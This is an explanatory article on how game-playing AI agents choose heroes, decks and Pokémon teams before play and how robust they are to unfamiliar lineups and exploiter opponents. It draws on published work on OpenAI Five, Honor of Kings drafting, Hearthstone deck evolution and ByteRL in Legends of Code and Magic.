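# Team selection and adversarial opponents: how robust are trained game-playing agents?

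## What is chosen before a game, and what does it mean for an agent to be robust?

In many competitive games, players make choices before play starts: they pick heroes in Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, build a deck of cards in Hearthstone, and decide which creatures to bring in competitive Pokémon. A side's lineup is what it takes into the game, and the selection phase is the stage in which the sides choose their lineups. A poor lineup can lose a game that skilful play would otherwise have won, so a program that plays the whole game must also choose its lineup well.

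Each trained agent discussed here has a playing policy, the learned rule that chooses moves once the selection phase is over. Researchers usually train it by self-play, in which the agent plays against itself many times and each update makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The other common method is behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy the moves in recorded games. Trained agents can be very strong. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that their Honor of Kings agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. But that record covers only the lineups and opponents in those matches. An agent is robust to the extent that it also plays well with a lineup it would not have picked and against an opponent built to beat it.

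### Three kinds of selection phase

In Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one hero. Before the game, the teams take turns drafting heroes from a shared pool, and everyone sees every pick. In Honor of Kings, the first team picks one hero, the teams then alternate two picks at a time, and the second team makes the single last pick, which the first team cannot answer. A hero's value depends on the heroes already taken. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Medusa in Dota 2, who relies on a reserve of mana to stay alive, and Anti-Mage, whose skill reduces an opponent's mana. A team that picks Medusa early lets the other team respond with Anti-Mage. Because every pick is visible, the paper treats the draft as a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, like chess and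 Go.

Card games replace the draft with deck building, which the opponent does not see. Legends of Code and Magic is a small card game designed for AI research. In version 1.5, the game generates a new pool of 120 cards before each match, and each player picks a 30-card deck from it, one card at a time, with at most two copies of any card. Haluška and Schmid (2024) note in *Learning to Beat ByteRL* that the deck stays unknown to the opponent until the battle begins. A player therefore cannot choose a card to counter a particular card in the opponent's deck, as Anti-Mage counters Medusa. The deck has to do well against the whole range of decks the opponent might have built.

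In competitive Pokémon's official doubles format (VGC), each player brings a team of six creatures. At team preview, both players see all twelve, and each then secretly picks four of their own six, two to start and two in reserve. Suppose one of the opponent's six is a fast attacker and only one of yours can stop it. Leaving your defender out is a good choice only if the opponent leaves the attacker out too, and neither player learns the other's picks until both have committed. Yu (2026) remarks in *PokaiTrainer* that the four creatures an agent brings are the first thing human opponents read in a best-of-three series.

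Pokémon players also face a version of deck building, because someone has to assemble the six Pokémon. Tournament players do this in advance and keep the same team. The two problems differ enormously in size.

### How many lineups there are

In a hero game with a pool of 18 heroes, one team can field any of C(18,5) = 8,568 sets of five, and the other can field any of C(13,5) = 1,287 sets from the remaining 13. That makes 11,027,016 possible matchups, which agrees with the "11 million possible team matchups" that OpenAI (2018) gave for its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five. Ye and colleagues worked with 40 heroes, which gives more than 200 billion matchups.

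| Game and pool | What the number counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hero game, 17 heroes | matchups of two lineups | 4,900,896 |
| Hero game, 18 heroes | matchups of two lineups | 11,027,016 |
| Honor of Kings, 40 heroes | matchups of two lineups | 213,610,453,056 |
| Honor of Kings, 102 heroes | matchups of two lineups | about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Legends of Code and Magic 1.5, one pool of 120 cards | decks for one player | about 10³¹ |
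| Pokémon VGC, team preview | choices for one player | 90 |
| Pokémon VGC, team building | teams for one player | about 10¹³⁹ |

The 90 choices at team preview come from 15 ways to pick four creatures out of six and 6 ways to pick the starting pair. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates the last number in the table for the games Pokémon Scarlet and Violet. It first counts the ways to configure a single creature: four moves out of roughly a hundred, three abilities, 223 items, two genders, 19 "Tera types" and about 5.2 billion ways to distribute its statistics. That gives about 5 × 10²⁰ configurations. Six such creatures, drawn from about 750 species, give 4.6 × 10¹³⁸ teams.

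Many of the 10¹³⁹ possible teams amount to nearly the same strategy. The statistics alone contribute a factor of about 10⁵⁸, and a team with one point moved from speed to defence will usually play much like the original. Yu says the grid of possible statistics matters less than its size suggests. Still, the estimate shows that no program can list and try every team. A computer can easily list 11 million matchups, but at 200 billion a complete search of the draft is already impractical, according to Ye and colleagues.

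### What a lineup is worth

A lineup has no strength of its own. Write c1 and c2 for the two lineups, π1 and π2 for the playing policies that control them, and R for the result, +1 if the first player wins and −1 if the second does. The value of c1 against c2 is then the expected result

v(c1, c2; π1, π2) = E[R],

where the average runs over the luck in the game and over any random choices that the two policies make. A value of 0 means an even game. A value of 0.6 means that the first player wins 80% of the time, because the chance of winning is (1 + v)/2.

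The final version of the Pokémon benchmark *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) averages this quantity over teams drawn at random for both players. The average suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to test how well an agent plays a team it is given, not how well it builds one. An agent that chooses its own lineup faces a different problem, which a payoff matrix helps describe. The matrix has one side's lineups as rows, the other side's as columns, and the value or win rate in each cell. At team preview, the two players in effect pick a row and a column at the same time. In a draft, they narrow the matrix pick by pick until one cell is left. In both cases, the selection phase is itself a game whose payoffs come from the play that follows.

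So if the playing policy changes, the matrix changes too. Chen and colleagues collected 30 million Honor of Kings matches that their trained AI had played against itself and 30 million played by strong humans, with the same 95 heroes in both sets. Individual heroes' average win rates ranged from 41.4% to 55.4% in the human games and from 26.4% to 81.9% in the AI games. They suggest that heroes affect the result more in the AI games because near-identical policies play both sides, while differences between human players obscure the heroes' effect. These averages are for single heroes and don't directly measure the strength of whole lineups. Still, a hero that wins 80% of its AI games wins at most 55.4% of its human games, so a drafting program trained on one set would misjudge heroes' win rates in the other.

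The value of each cell also has to be estimated, because a finished draft, unlike a finished game of Go, has no winner. Ye and colleagues trained a win predictor on games their own agent had played. This model takes the ten heroes and estimates each side's chance of winning. Yu's program has a table of only 90 by 90 to fill at team preview, and it fills each cell by starting that battle and searching ahead. Both methods estimate how much a lineup is worth when a particular player uses it.

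### A cycle of three lineups

Suppose a game has only three lineups, X, Y, and Z. X beats Y in 80% of games, Y beats Z in 55%, and Z beats X in 60%. The payoff matrix below gives the win rate of each row lineup against each column lineup.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Y | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Z | 60% | 45% | 50% |

No lineup here is best against every opponent, because X tends to beat Y, Y tends to beat Z, and Z tends to beat X. This kind of cycle is called intransitivity. Against an opponent who picks among the three at random, X does best, winning about 57% of games on average. But if a player always chooses X, an opponent who notices will switch to Z and win 60% of games.

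In game theory, the opponent's switch to Z is called a best response, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. The player can counter this with a mixed strategy, choosing at random among the lineups with fixed probabilities, so that the opponent can't prepare for a single lineup. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of the X, Y, Z game is 50%, since both sides have the same options.

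Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a player's shortfall as the value of the game minus what the player gets against a best response. The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the average of the two players' shortfalls. Always choosing X has a shortfall of 10 percentage points, and always choosing Y has a shortfall of 30. Always choosing Z has a shortfall of only 5, although Z looks worse than X against a random opponent.

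This applies to playing policies as well as lineups. In the 2025 version of their benchmark, Angliss and colleagues had eleven Pokémon agents play each other, 100 games a pair, with both sides using the same team. An agent that had trained against its own past versions beat a second agent 83–17. The second beat a third, which had trained against an equilibrium mixture of past versions, also 83–17. The third then beat the first 62–38. This last result is the least certain, because 100 games leave a margin of error of about ten points either way and eleven agents give many chances for a cycle to appear by luck. But the same table contains other cycles, and the lineup can't be the cause because both sides used the same team. The results became more orderly when agents trained with more teams.

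Ordinary match results can therefore understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. A strong reference program won an average of 0.72 a game from a quickly trained agent, but an exact best response would have won more than three times as much. By that measure, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a program that chose its actions at random.

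In large games, nobody can compute an exact best response. But once one agent's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so standard training methods apply. An agent trained this way to beat one fixed opponent is called an exploiter. Its winnings are a lower bound on the true exploitability, because a better exploiter might win more. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training the exploiter needed.

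### Three ways to fail

When an agent loses, the four arguments of v(c1, c2; π1, π2) help locate the fault. The agent may have chosen a poor c1, its policy π1 may play a reasonable c1 badly, or π2 may be a style of opponent that it never met in training.

Choosing a poor lineup is the easiest fault to picture, and it includes choosing predictably, like the player who always takes X. Researchers can isolate this fault by keeping the playing policy fixed and changing only how lineups are chosen. Ye and colleagues did this with their 40-hero agent. Over 1,000 matches, lineups from their drafting program won 86% of games against lineups picked at random.

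An agent can also play an unfamiliar lineup badly. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a one-on-one version of the game. An agent trained to play the hero Diaochan against a scripted Diaochan won 90% of its games. When the scripted opponent played other heroes, the agent's win rate dropped sharply, in some matchups to zero. It also dropped when the agent played a different hero against Diaochan, which is unsurprising because the same button then triggers a different skill. The drop against new opponents is harder to interpret, because some of them may be bad matchups for Diaochan. But training on five matchups instead of one improved results across the tests, so at least part of the drop came from lack of practice.

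Finally, an agent can have a good lineup that it knows well and still lose to an opponent whose style is unfamiliar. ByteRL was the leading agent in Legends of Code and Magic and had also beaten a top-10 Hearthstone player from China. Haluška and Schmid trained an agent to exploit it, first by behaviour cloning on ByteRL's games and then by reinforcement learning (training from wins and losses). They found ByteRL's play in Legends of Code and Magic highly exploitable. In their tests ByteRL drafted the decks for both sides, so a poor choice of cards cannot explain its losses.

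## How does an agent draft when the possible picks can be searched?

Every pick in a draft is visible, so a program can look ahead as a chess program does. For each hero it could take, it works out the other side's best reply, then its own best answer, and so on until both lineups are complete. The X, Y, Z matrix shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose the first player openly takes one of the three lineups, and the second player then takes one of the remaining two.

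| First pick | Average over the two replies | Best reply | Win rate after the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | Z | 40% |
| Y | 37.5% | X | 20% |
| Z | 52.5% | Y | 45% |

A first player who chooses by averages takes X and wins only 40% of games, because the second player answers with Z. Choosing by the last column instead leads the first player to take Z and win 45%. This second rule, which game theorists call minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The first player can't secure more than 45% here, which is five percentage points less than they would win with best play if both sides chose in secret.

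### How OpenAI Five drafted

In June 2018 OpenAI Five did not draft, because both sides in its test matches played the same five heroes. OpenAI dropped that rule for a public match on 5 August, in which each team would choose from a pool of 18 heroes.

The drafting program grew out of a win-probability output that OpenAI had added to the playing network in late June so that its researchers could see what the network predicted during a game. In the OpenAI (2018) network diagram dated the day after the match, this output is one small layer beside those that choose the agent's actions and targets. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* how the output learns. Training splits each game into stretches of about thirty seconds. For the last stretch, which contains the result, the target is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For every earlier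 stretch, the target is the network's own estimate at the end of that stretch. Over many games, the results come to influence even the estimates for the opening seconds.

At the opening of a game, the main thing that varies is which heroes are on which team, so a win estimate made then is an estimate for the matchup, and nobody has to play the game to get it. OpenAI made an artificial first frame (a snapshot of the game in the form the network receives) for each of the 11 million matchups and used the network's estimates to fill in the whole payoff matrix. A tree search over the possible picks then found the best draft. The work took a week. It helped that OpenAI Five had trained with randomly chosen heroes, because if it had always played a few favourite lineups, most of the estimates would have rested on little training data.

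Berner and colleagues describe the search in more detail for the later version with 17 heroes. The program uses dynamic programming. It works backwards from the finished drafts, whose values it already has, and stores each answer for reuse. A position with nine heroes chosen gets the value of the best finished draft that the team picking last can reach from it. Positions with eight heroes get their values from those with nine, and so on back to the empty draft. Storing the answers saves a lot of computation because a position's value depends on which heroes each team has, not the order of the picks. There are about 70 billion ways to order ten picks from 17 heroes, but only about 10.7 million different positions, including the 4.9 million finished drafts.

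On 5 August, OpenAI Five played against five players ranked in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. After the first draft, it predicted a 95% chance of winning, while human observers thought the matchup was about even. Both estimates could have been right, because the network had learned from games in which versions of OpenAI Five controlled both teams. OpenAI Five won in 21 minutes and 37 seconds. After the second draft, it predicted a 76.2% chance of winning, and it won in 24 minutes and 53 seconds. VentureBeat reported that the human team destroyed none of OpenAI Five's defensive towers in the first game and one in the second. OpenAI Five lost the third game, for which the audience had picked its heroes.

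Two wins are weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, since a team with an even chance in each game would win both a quarter of the time. They also don't show how much the drafts contributed, because OpenAI Five might have beaten these players with other lineups. Four days later, it lost two of three drafted games against Team Secret, a professional team.

The drafting program made OpenAI Five's picks in its first game against OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. Before any pick, the program estimated OpenAI Five's chance of winning at 52.8%. OG picked first, and the estimate rose to 65.1%. The program's minimax search already accounts for the opponent's best pick, so the estimate rises only when the opponent makes a worse one. OG's second and third picks raised it further. OG's last two picks left it unchanged, which means the program would have made the same choices.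 OpenAI Five won the game and the series.

Berner and colleagues also report that, before any picks, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning from the Radiant corner of the map was 54% if it picked first and 53% if it picked second. In this pool, picking first therefore raised a team's estimated chance of winning by about one percentage point, whereas in the X, Y, Z game picking first lowered it by five. The difference may be because each side here still has several picks left in which to respond.

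### Searching a draft without listing every matchup

Training, rather than search, limited the size of OpenAI's hero pool. OpenAI (2019) spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the agent was learning the new ones too slowly to play them at a professional level in time for the OG match. The search could have handled the larger pool, because 25 heroes give 824 million matchups, which a computer can still list.

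The Honor of Kings program in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not use minimax because the table for 40 heroes is 43,586 times as large as the table for 17. A large cluster could perhaps fill such a table once, if the win predictor were small and fast. But the values change whenever the agent or the game does, and the full game's 102 heroes would make the table another 25,000 times as large. Programmers usually shorten a minimax search by pruning branches that can't affect the decision, but Chen and colleagues say that this doesn't save enough when the pool is large.

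Monte Carlo tree search avoids the full table by sampling possible continuations of the draft and spending most of its time on the promising ones. Chen, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *The Art of Drafting*, applied it to drafts from a pool of 111 Dota 2 heroes. Their program, DraftArtist, keeps a tree of the positions it has examined, with the current position at the root. It then repeats four steps as often as time allows:

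1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree. At each position it follows the hero a with the highest value of w(a) + c√(log n / n(a)). Here w(a) is the average result so far after picking a, n is the number of visits to the position, and n(a) is the number of those visits in which the program tried a. The first term favours heroes that have done well and the second favours heroes it has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance.
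2. Expansion. When it reaches a position with untried heroes, it adds one of them to the tree.
3. Simulation. It fills the remaining places with random picks, and a win predictor scores the ten heroes that result.
4. Backpropagation. It adds that score to the average of every position it passed through on the way down.

The search calculates the average result at each position from the point of view of the team about to pick, so on the opponent's turns the selection step tends to choose heroes that are good for the opponent. With enough repetitions the search converges to the minimax pick, and the program can stop at any point and take the best hero found so far.

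The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the pool. With over a hundred heroes to choose from, the first hundred repetitions try each hero at most once, so the program can't yet tell which ones to focus on. In simulated drafts against a program that always took the available hero with the highest win rate, DraftArtist with 200 repetitions narrowly lost, with a mean predicted win rate of 48.4%. With 1,600 repetitions it reached 61.1% and took about 1.1 seconds per pick. Doubling the repetitions from 800 to 1,600 added little, as the longer search scored only 51.3% against the shorter one. The method also handles bans, in which a team removes a hero from the pool for both sides. Bans lengthen the draft from 10 steps to 22, and with them DraftArtist's win rate against the highest-win-rate program rose slightly, to 62.7%.

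Random completions weaken this method because a good early pick can look bad when the random picks after it are bad. The program therefore needs many completions to get a reliable average. For Honor of Kings, Ye and colleagues kept the other three steps but replaced the random completions with a value network, a model that directly estimates how good an unfinished draft is.

The researchers first trained the win predictor on 30 million matches that their finished agent had played against itself. Then they ran simulated drafts in which search programs picked for both sides. The win predictor scored each finished draft, and every position in that draft was labeled with the score. Ten million drafts with ten positions each gave 100 million training examples for the value network, which also takes whose turn it is as an input. During a real draft, the search can then get the value of a new position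 from the network in one step.

This program's lineups won 86% of games against random lineups and 68% against lineups made by always taking the hero with the highest win rate. The second comparison is more useful because even a simple rule easily beats random picking. The value network may account for only a small part of these results. When Chen and colleagues later added components to a plain tree search one at a time, the value network improved the result slightly, and a second kind of network improved it more.

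### Drafting for a whole series

Professional teams usually play a best-of-three or best-of-five series. Under the rules Chen and colleagues consider, a team can't pick a hero it has already used in the series. A program that drafts each game separately will therefore use its best heroes early and have weaker ones left for later games.

JueWuDraft treats the series as one long draft, of 30 picks over three games or 50 over five, with the teams taking turns to pick first. It searches with a value network and a policy network. The policy network estimates how promising each available hero is, and the search starts with the highly rated ones so that it spends less time on the rest. Both networks learn from JueWuDraft's own simulated drafts. Training took about 2 hours for single games and 32 hours for best-of-five series.

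To make early picks account for later games, the program changes what a pick earns. The win predictor gives each finished draft a win chance φ, which the program rescales to z = 2φ − 1, so that an even game is worth 0. A pick made in game d of a series of D games then receives

z_d + z_(d+1) + … + z_D,

the total for its own game and all the games after it. In one simulated best-of-three series, the predictor gave JueWuDraft 56.3%, 71.8% and 65.1%. The rescaled values are 0.126, 0.436 and 0.302, so its picks in the first game earned 0.864 and its picks in the last game earned 0.302. JueWuDraft began that series without taking Liu Bei, the hero with the highest predicted win rate, although he would have improved its chances in the first game.

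Chen and colleagues tested JueWuDraft in 1,000 simulated drafts or series against each rival. Each side went first in half of them, and the opening hero was chosen at random so that the drafts would vary. The search-based programs had about one second per pick. They ran the whole test twice, once with a win predictor trained on AI games and once with one trained on human games. The table gives JueWuDraft's mean predicted win rate per game.

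| Rival | AI games: single | AI games: best of 3 | AI games: best of 5 | Human games: single | Human games: best of 3 | Human games: best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.0% | 75.6% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Highest win rate | 67.9% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 60.0% | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| DraftArtist | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.1% | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| JueWuDraft without credit for later games | – | 51.6% | 52.8% | – | 52.0% | 52.5% |

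The last row isolates the effect of planning for the series, which is small, at 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Without that planning, the agent still won 55.3% of best-of-three series against DraftArtist on the AI data. So at least half of the advantage there came from the networks, and the rest came from planning for the series.

JueWuDraft was trained to pick lineups that a predictor rated highly, and the same predictor scored the finished drafts without any games being played. The table therefore shows that JueWuDraft is better than its rivals at finding lineups the predictor rates highly. The simulations don't show whether those lineups win as often as predicted.

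A high total of win chances across a best-of-three series is also not quite the same as a high chance of winning the series, which takes two wins. *BPCoach* (2023), a study of drafting in professional tournaments, argues that a program can earn a good total from one very favourable game while being the underdog in the others. Suppose a team's chances in the three games are 95%, 30% and 30%. They average 51.7%, but if the games are independent, the team wins the series only 49% of the time. Three even games would give it 50%. The loss is small even in this lopsided case, so using the total seems tolerable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tried to train for the chance of winning the series, but the training did not settle, so they used the average instead.

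### What has to be true for the search to work

All these programs find a good pick only if the win chances predicted at the end of the search are right. In the X, Y, Z draft, suppose the predictor gives X a 46% chance against Z when the true figure is 40%. Minimax then picks X, because its worst case looks better than Z's 45%. This six-point error lowers the first player's chance of winning by five points, from 45% to 40%. More searching would not help, because it would lead to the same pick.

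Minimax also assumes that the opponent drafts by the same table. If the table is right, this assumption is safe: when the first player takes Z and the opponent carelessly replies with X, the first player wins 60% of games instead of 45%. But minimax can miss opportunities because it never relies on the opponent replying badly. For example, it would not take X against an opponent known to answer everything with Y, even though doing so would win 80% of games.

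The assumption does more harm when the opponent has good reasons to use a different table. OpenAI Five's program put a low value on the hero Earthshaker because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of his skills. That value is sensible when OpenAI Five is choosing for itself, but the program also applies it when the human team takes Earthshaker, and a human may play him well. In the OG draft, the program agreed with OG's choice of Riki, but Berner and colleagues say humans and OpenAI Five play this hero very differently, so the agreement may have been partly luck. Chen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for Honor of Kings, where professional teams have their own styles and a single win predictor can't represent them all. *The Art of Drafting* notes that its recommendations ignore whether players know how to use the heroes they receive.

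The table goes out of date when the playing policies or the game change. OpenAI removed the hero Lich from its pool after a Dota 2 update changed his abilities significantly, and it switched to another new version of the game eight days before the OG match. OpenAI's win-probability output was part of the playing network and trained with it, so OpenAI could update the table by running the network on the artificial frames again. The Honor of Kings program has a separate win predictor, trained on matches played by one finished agent. If that agent trains further, the predictor still reflects the old version until someone collects new matches and retrains it. The value network then needs retraining too, because its labels came from the predictor.

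## How are decks and teams built when there are too many to search?

A program that drafts heroes makes five picks for its side and can use a win predictor to evaluate any finished draft. Deck building is much harder to search. In Legends of Code and Magic, a player can build about 10³¹ decks from a single pool of cards, and the opponent's deck stays hidden. Some games also keep adding cards that no predictor has been trained on. Researchers have therefore tried copying human choices, evolving decks by trial and error, and training a single agent to both build its deck and play it.

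These methods improve different things. In the notation v(c1, c2; π1, π2), an evolutionary search changes the lineup c1 and tests it with a fixed playing policy. Joint training changes both c1 and the policy π1. A program that copies people doesn't use v, because its training rewards it for making the same choice as a person, whether or not that choice wins games.

### Copying human picks

In a Magic: The Gathering draft, each player opens a pack of 15 cards, keeps one and passes the rest to a neighbour. The players repeat this until the cards run out, then do the same with two more packs each, so everyone ends up with 45 cards. *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) used about 75 million picks recorded by websites to train a network that predicts which card a person will take.

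The network turns each card, and also the whole set of cards a player already holds, into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training compares three points at a time: a for the cards held, p for the card the person took, and n for a card the person left behind. It then tries to reduce

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between two points. This quantity reaches zero once the chosen card is closer to the held cards than the rejected card is, by a margin of at least 1. To draft, the program takes whichever available card lies closest to the cards it holds, so it can want a card for one deck and pass it over for another.

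Magic gets a new set of 200 to 300 cards several times a year. The researchers' earlier program gave every card its own input and could not handle cards it had not trained on. The 2024 network instead takes a description of each card, made from its attributes, rules text, image and statistics on how people use it. To imitate the release of a new set, the researchers left one set out of training. On that set, the network made the same pick as the person 55% of the time, compared with 66% on sets it had trained on and about 22% for random picks.

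However, even for the left-out cards, the network's inputs included how often people had picked each card and how often they had won with it. These statistics aren't available on the day a set is released. In a smaller experiment, with a network trained on a single set, agreement on unseen sets was 36% without the statistics and 43% with them. The statistics alone gave 42%. Agreement on the first day of a new set would therefore probably be below 55%.

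None of these figures measures how good the decks are. People make mistakes, and they sometimes take different cards when faced with the same choice, so no program can reach 100%. A program that drafted better than people would score lower wherever it improved on their picks. When a program disagrees with the human pick, the score is also the same whether it chose an equally good card or passed up one that the deck depends on, which may lose the game.

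Finding out which disagreements matter would require playing the decks. *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss* (2024), by the same three researchers, describes playing the full game of Magic as a large unsolved problem. Until it is solved, copying people is a reasonable way to get a sensible deck, but nobody can say how strong that deck is.

### Evolving decks against other decks

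Hearthstone simulators have scripted players that follow hand-written rules and finish games quickly, so a program can test a deck by playing it. In *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019) searched the decks that players can build from the game's two original card sets, about 1.4 × 10³⁵ for each hero class. Their program makes a new deck by randomly replacing cards in a good one. Half the time it replaces one card, a quarter of the time two, and so on. The new deck then plays 200 games. Its fitness is the difference in health between the two players at the end of each game, summed over all the games, so a large win counts for more than a narrow one.

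MAP-Elites, the algorithm that the researchers adapted, sorts decks into cells and keeps the best deck in each. If the search kept only the fittest decks overall, it could soon fill up with near-copies of one deck. Players spend mana to play cards, and their supply grows from turn to turn. A deck's cell depends on the average mana cost of its cards and on how much those costs vary, so decks with very low and very high average costs don't compete for the same cell.

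In the first round, the opponents used starter decks, which every player owns. In the second, they used the best decks from the first round. The second-round decks won fewer of their test games because they faced better opponents, but they did better than the first-round decks when the two groups played each other.

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, extended this into a contest with many rounds. Their method, GAME, takes two hero classes and evolves each one's decks in turn against the other's. Suppose the classes are Mage and Priest, and it is time to improve the Priest decks. One generation then goes as follows:

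1. The program fixes 50 Mage decks from the previous generation as opponents. For each of them it opens an archive with room for 20 Priest decks.
2. The last 50 Priest decks play all 50 Mage decks, and the results put the first entries into the archives.
3. The program picks one of the Mage decks at random, takes a Priest deck from the archives and replaces one or more of its cards to make a new candidate.
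4. The candidate plays 50 games against that Mage deck, going first in half of them. Its fitness is the average difference in final health, which lies between −30 and 30.
5. If the Mage deck's archive has room, the candidate goes in. If the archive is full, a candidate whose card costs are unusual enough replaces one of the two most similar decks there. Any other candidate gets in only by scoring higher than the deck it most resembles.
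6. After 10,000 candidates, the program sorts all the archived Priest decks into 50 groups by their card costs and takes the best deck from each group. These 50 become the fixed opponents while the Mage decks evolve.

Anne and colleagues ran GAME for eight generations on each of five pairs of classes. They compared it with a one-sided search that tried the same number of candidates against a single starter deck. When the resulting decks played each other, GAME's were significantly better in seven of ten comparisons, and the other three showed no significant difference. The two methods' best decks did about equally well against the starter deck, but those from the one-sided search lost much of their strength against other opponents. The one-sided search explored more widely, covering about twice as much of the range of card costs as GAME.

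The researchers ran GAME only once for each pair of classes. The significance tests compare the best 50 decks from each search, which are often variants of one another. A second run might therefore give a different count than seven out of ten.

### A good deck for which player?

In both studies the opposing decks change but the scripted player stays the same, so the search does not favour decks that would suit other players.

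Fontaine and colleagues evolved decks using a scripted player with two styles, and the decks contained different cards depending on the style. The aggressive style tries to deal damage as fast as possible, while the control style first tries to take charge of the board. With the same hunter hero and the same available cards, 96.5% of the decks evolved with the aggressive style contained the card Earthen Ring Farseer, compared with at most a quarter of those evolved with the control style. Explosive Shot was in 70% of the control decks and at most a quarter of the aggressive ones.

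The script in GAME's Hearthstone tests is greedier. It destroys as many of the opponent's minions (cards that stay on the board and fight) as it can, then deals as much damage as possible, ignoring combinations of cards. About 65% of the available cards are minions, so a typical 30-card deck would have roughly 20, but every evolved deck had at least 26 and the median was 29. A person who can plan combinations would have good reason to include more spells. Anne and colleagues propose using a stronger player in future work.

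A more direct test would give each script the other's decks and count how many more games it lost. Neither study reports such a test, so the size of the loss is unknown. Evolved decks also depend on the current rules. After Fontaine and colleagues weakened Sunwalker and five other popular cards, the share of paladin control decks that included Sunwalker fell from 99% to 29%.

### Building and playing as one game

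In a Legends of Code and Magic battle, players draw cards from their decks and spend mana to play them. Creature cards fight in one of two lanes, and other cards strengthen or harm creatures and players. A player who runs out of health loses. Neither player can see the other's hand.

The game has two competition versions. In version 1.2, the cards come from a fixed list of 160, and a player makes 30 picks from three cards at a time. A programmer can rank the 160 cards in advance and have the agent take the highest-ranked of the three each time. Version 1.5 replaces all its cards before every match, so an agent can't rely on such a ranking and has to judge each card from its cost, attack, health and abilities. The agent also has far more choice than in version 1.2, where a draft allows only 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, sequences of picks.

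Entrants in version 1.2 had mostly built the deck with one method and played the battle with another. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic)*, trained ByteRL to do both. Reinforcement learning uses trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions in recorded games. Each of ByteRL's trajectories contains the 30 card picks followed by all the moves of the battle. The only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

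The same network estimates the expected result at every step of both stages. As it learns which decks do well in battle, its estimates for finished decks improve, and these improve its estimates for earlier picks, so nobody has to define a good deck. The network also carries a summary of the deck into the battle, so the playing policy can adapt to the drafted cards.

ByteRL's original training discounted rewards by 1% per step, which weakened the link between the picks and the result. In a 100-step game, the result counted for only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of its full value at the first pick. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Hearthstone and removed the discount. The new version won about 57% of its games against the old one.

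### Learning against past versions

An agent that trains only against its current self can keep cycling through the same strategies. In the X, Y, Z game, it would answer X with Z, Z with Y, and Y with X again. Fictitious play reduces this problem by training each new policy against a mixture of all the earlier ones. Smooth fictitious play also rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random, which prevents abrupt switches between options.

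With smooth fictitious play, the average of all the policies approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the newest policy may keep circling it. Using the average requires training another network to imitate it. Xi and colleagues use optimistic smooth fictitious play, which counts the newest policy twice. After three rounds, the three policies have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. The extra weight acts as a prediction that the opponent's next policy will resemble its last. They show that this method is equivalent to one that others had already proved to converge, so the newest policy itself approaches equilibrium and can be used directly.

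The proof assumes that every new policy is an exact smooth best response to the mixture, but ByteRL's training only approximates this. The agent played 60% of its games against its current self and the rest against stored earlier versions. Its current version joined the store once it clearly beat every version already there, or after several training periods without doing so. ByteRL therefore has no guarantee of being close to equilibrium, and the exploiter that Haluška and Schmid trained against it suggests it was not close.

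### How well joint training worked

ByteRL won both tracks of the 2022 competition. In version 1.5 it won 84% of its games, and the second-placed agent won 75%. In version 1.2 the figures were 95% and 74%. These results don't isolate the benefit of training the two stages together, because ByteRL also had a lot of computing power. Its version 1.5 agent trained for about three days on 24 graphics processors and 14,400 processor cores.

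Xi and colleagues therefore compared joint training with alternating training, in which the program improves deck building while the playing policy stays fixed, then improves the policy while deck building stays fixed. All three methods in the table were given the same amount of computation. The opponent in version 1.2 was DrainPower, a strong competition entry. In version 1.5 it was the agent from the table's first row.

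| Training method | Win rate, version 1.2 | Win rate, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, with an evolved formula for scoring cards | 64.7% | 50% |
| Alternating, with learned card picks | 68% | 56.5% |
| Joint | 81% | 65.5% |

In version 1.5, learning the picks added 6.5 percentage points to the formula's result, and joint training added another nine. None of the agents compared shared network parameters between the two stages, so shared card knowledge doesn't explain joint training's advantage. A likely reason is that alternating training has some of the weakness of a fixed script. While deck building improves, the playing policy can't learn to use the new decks, so a deck that needs a different style of play looks worse than it is.

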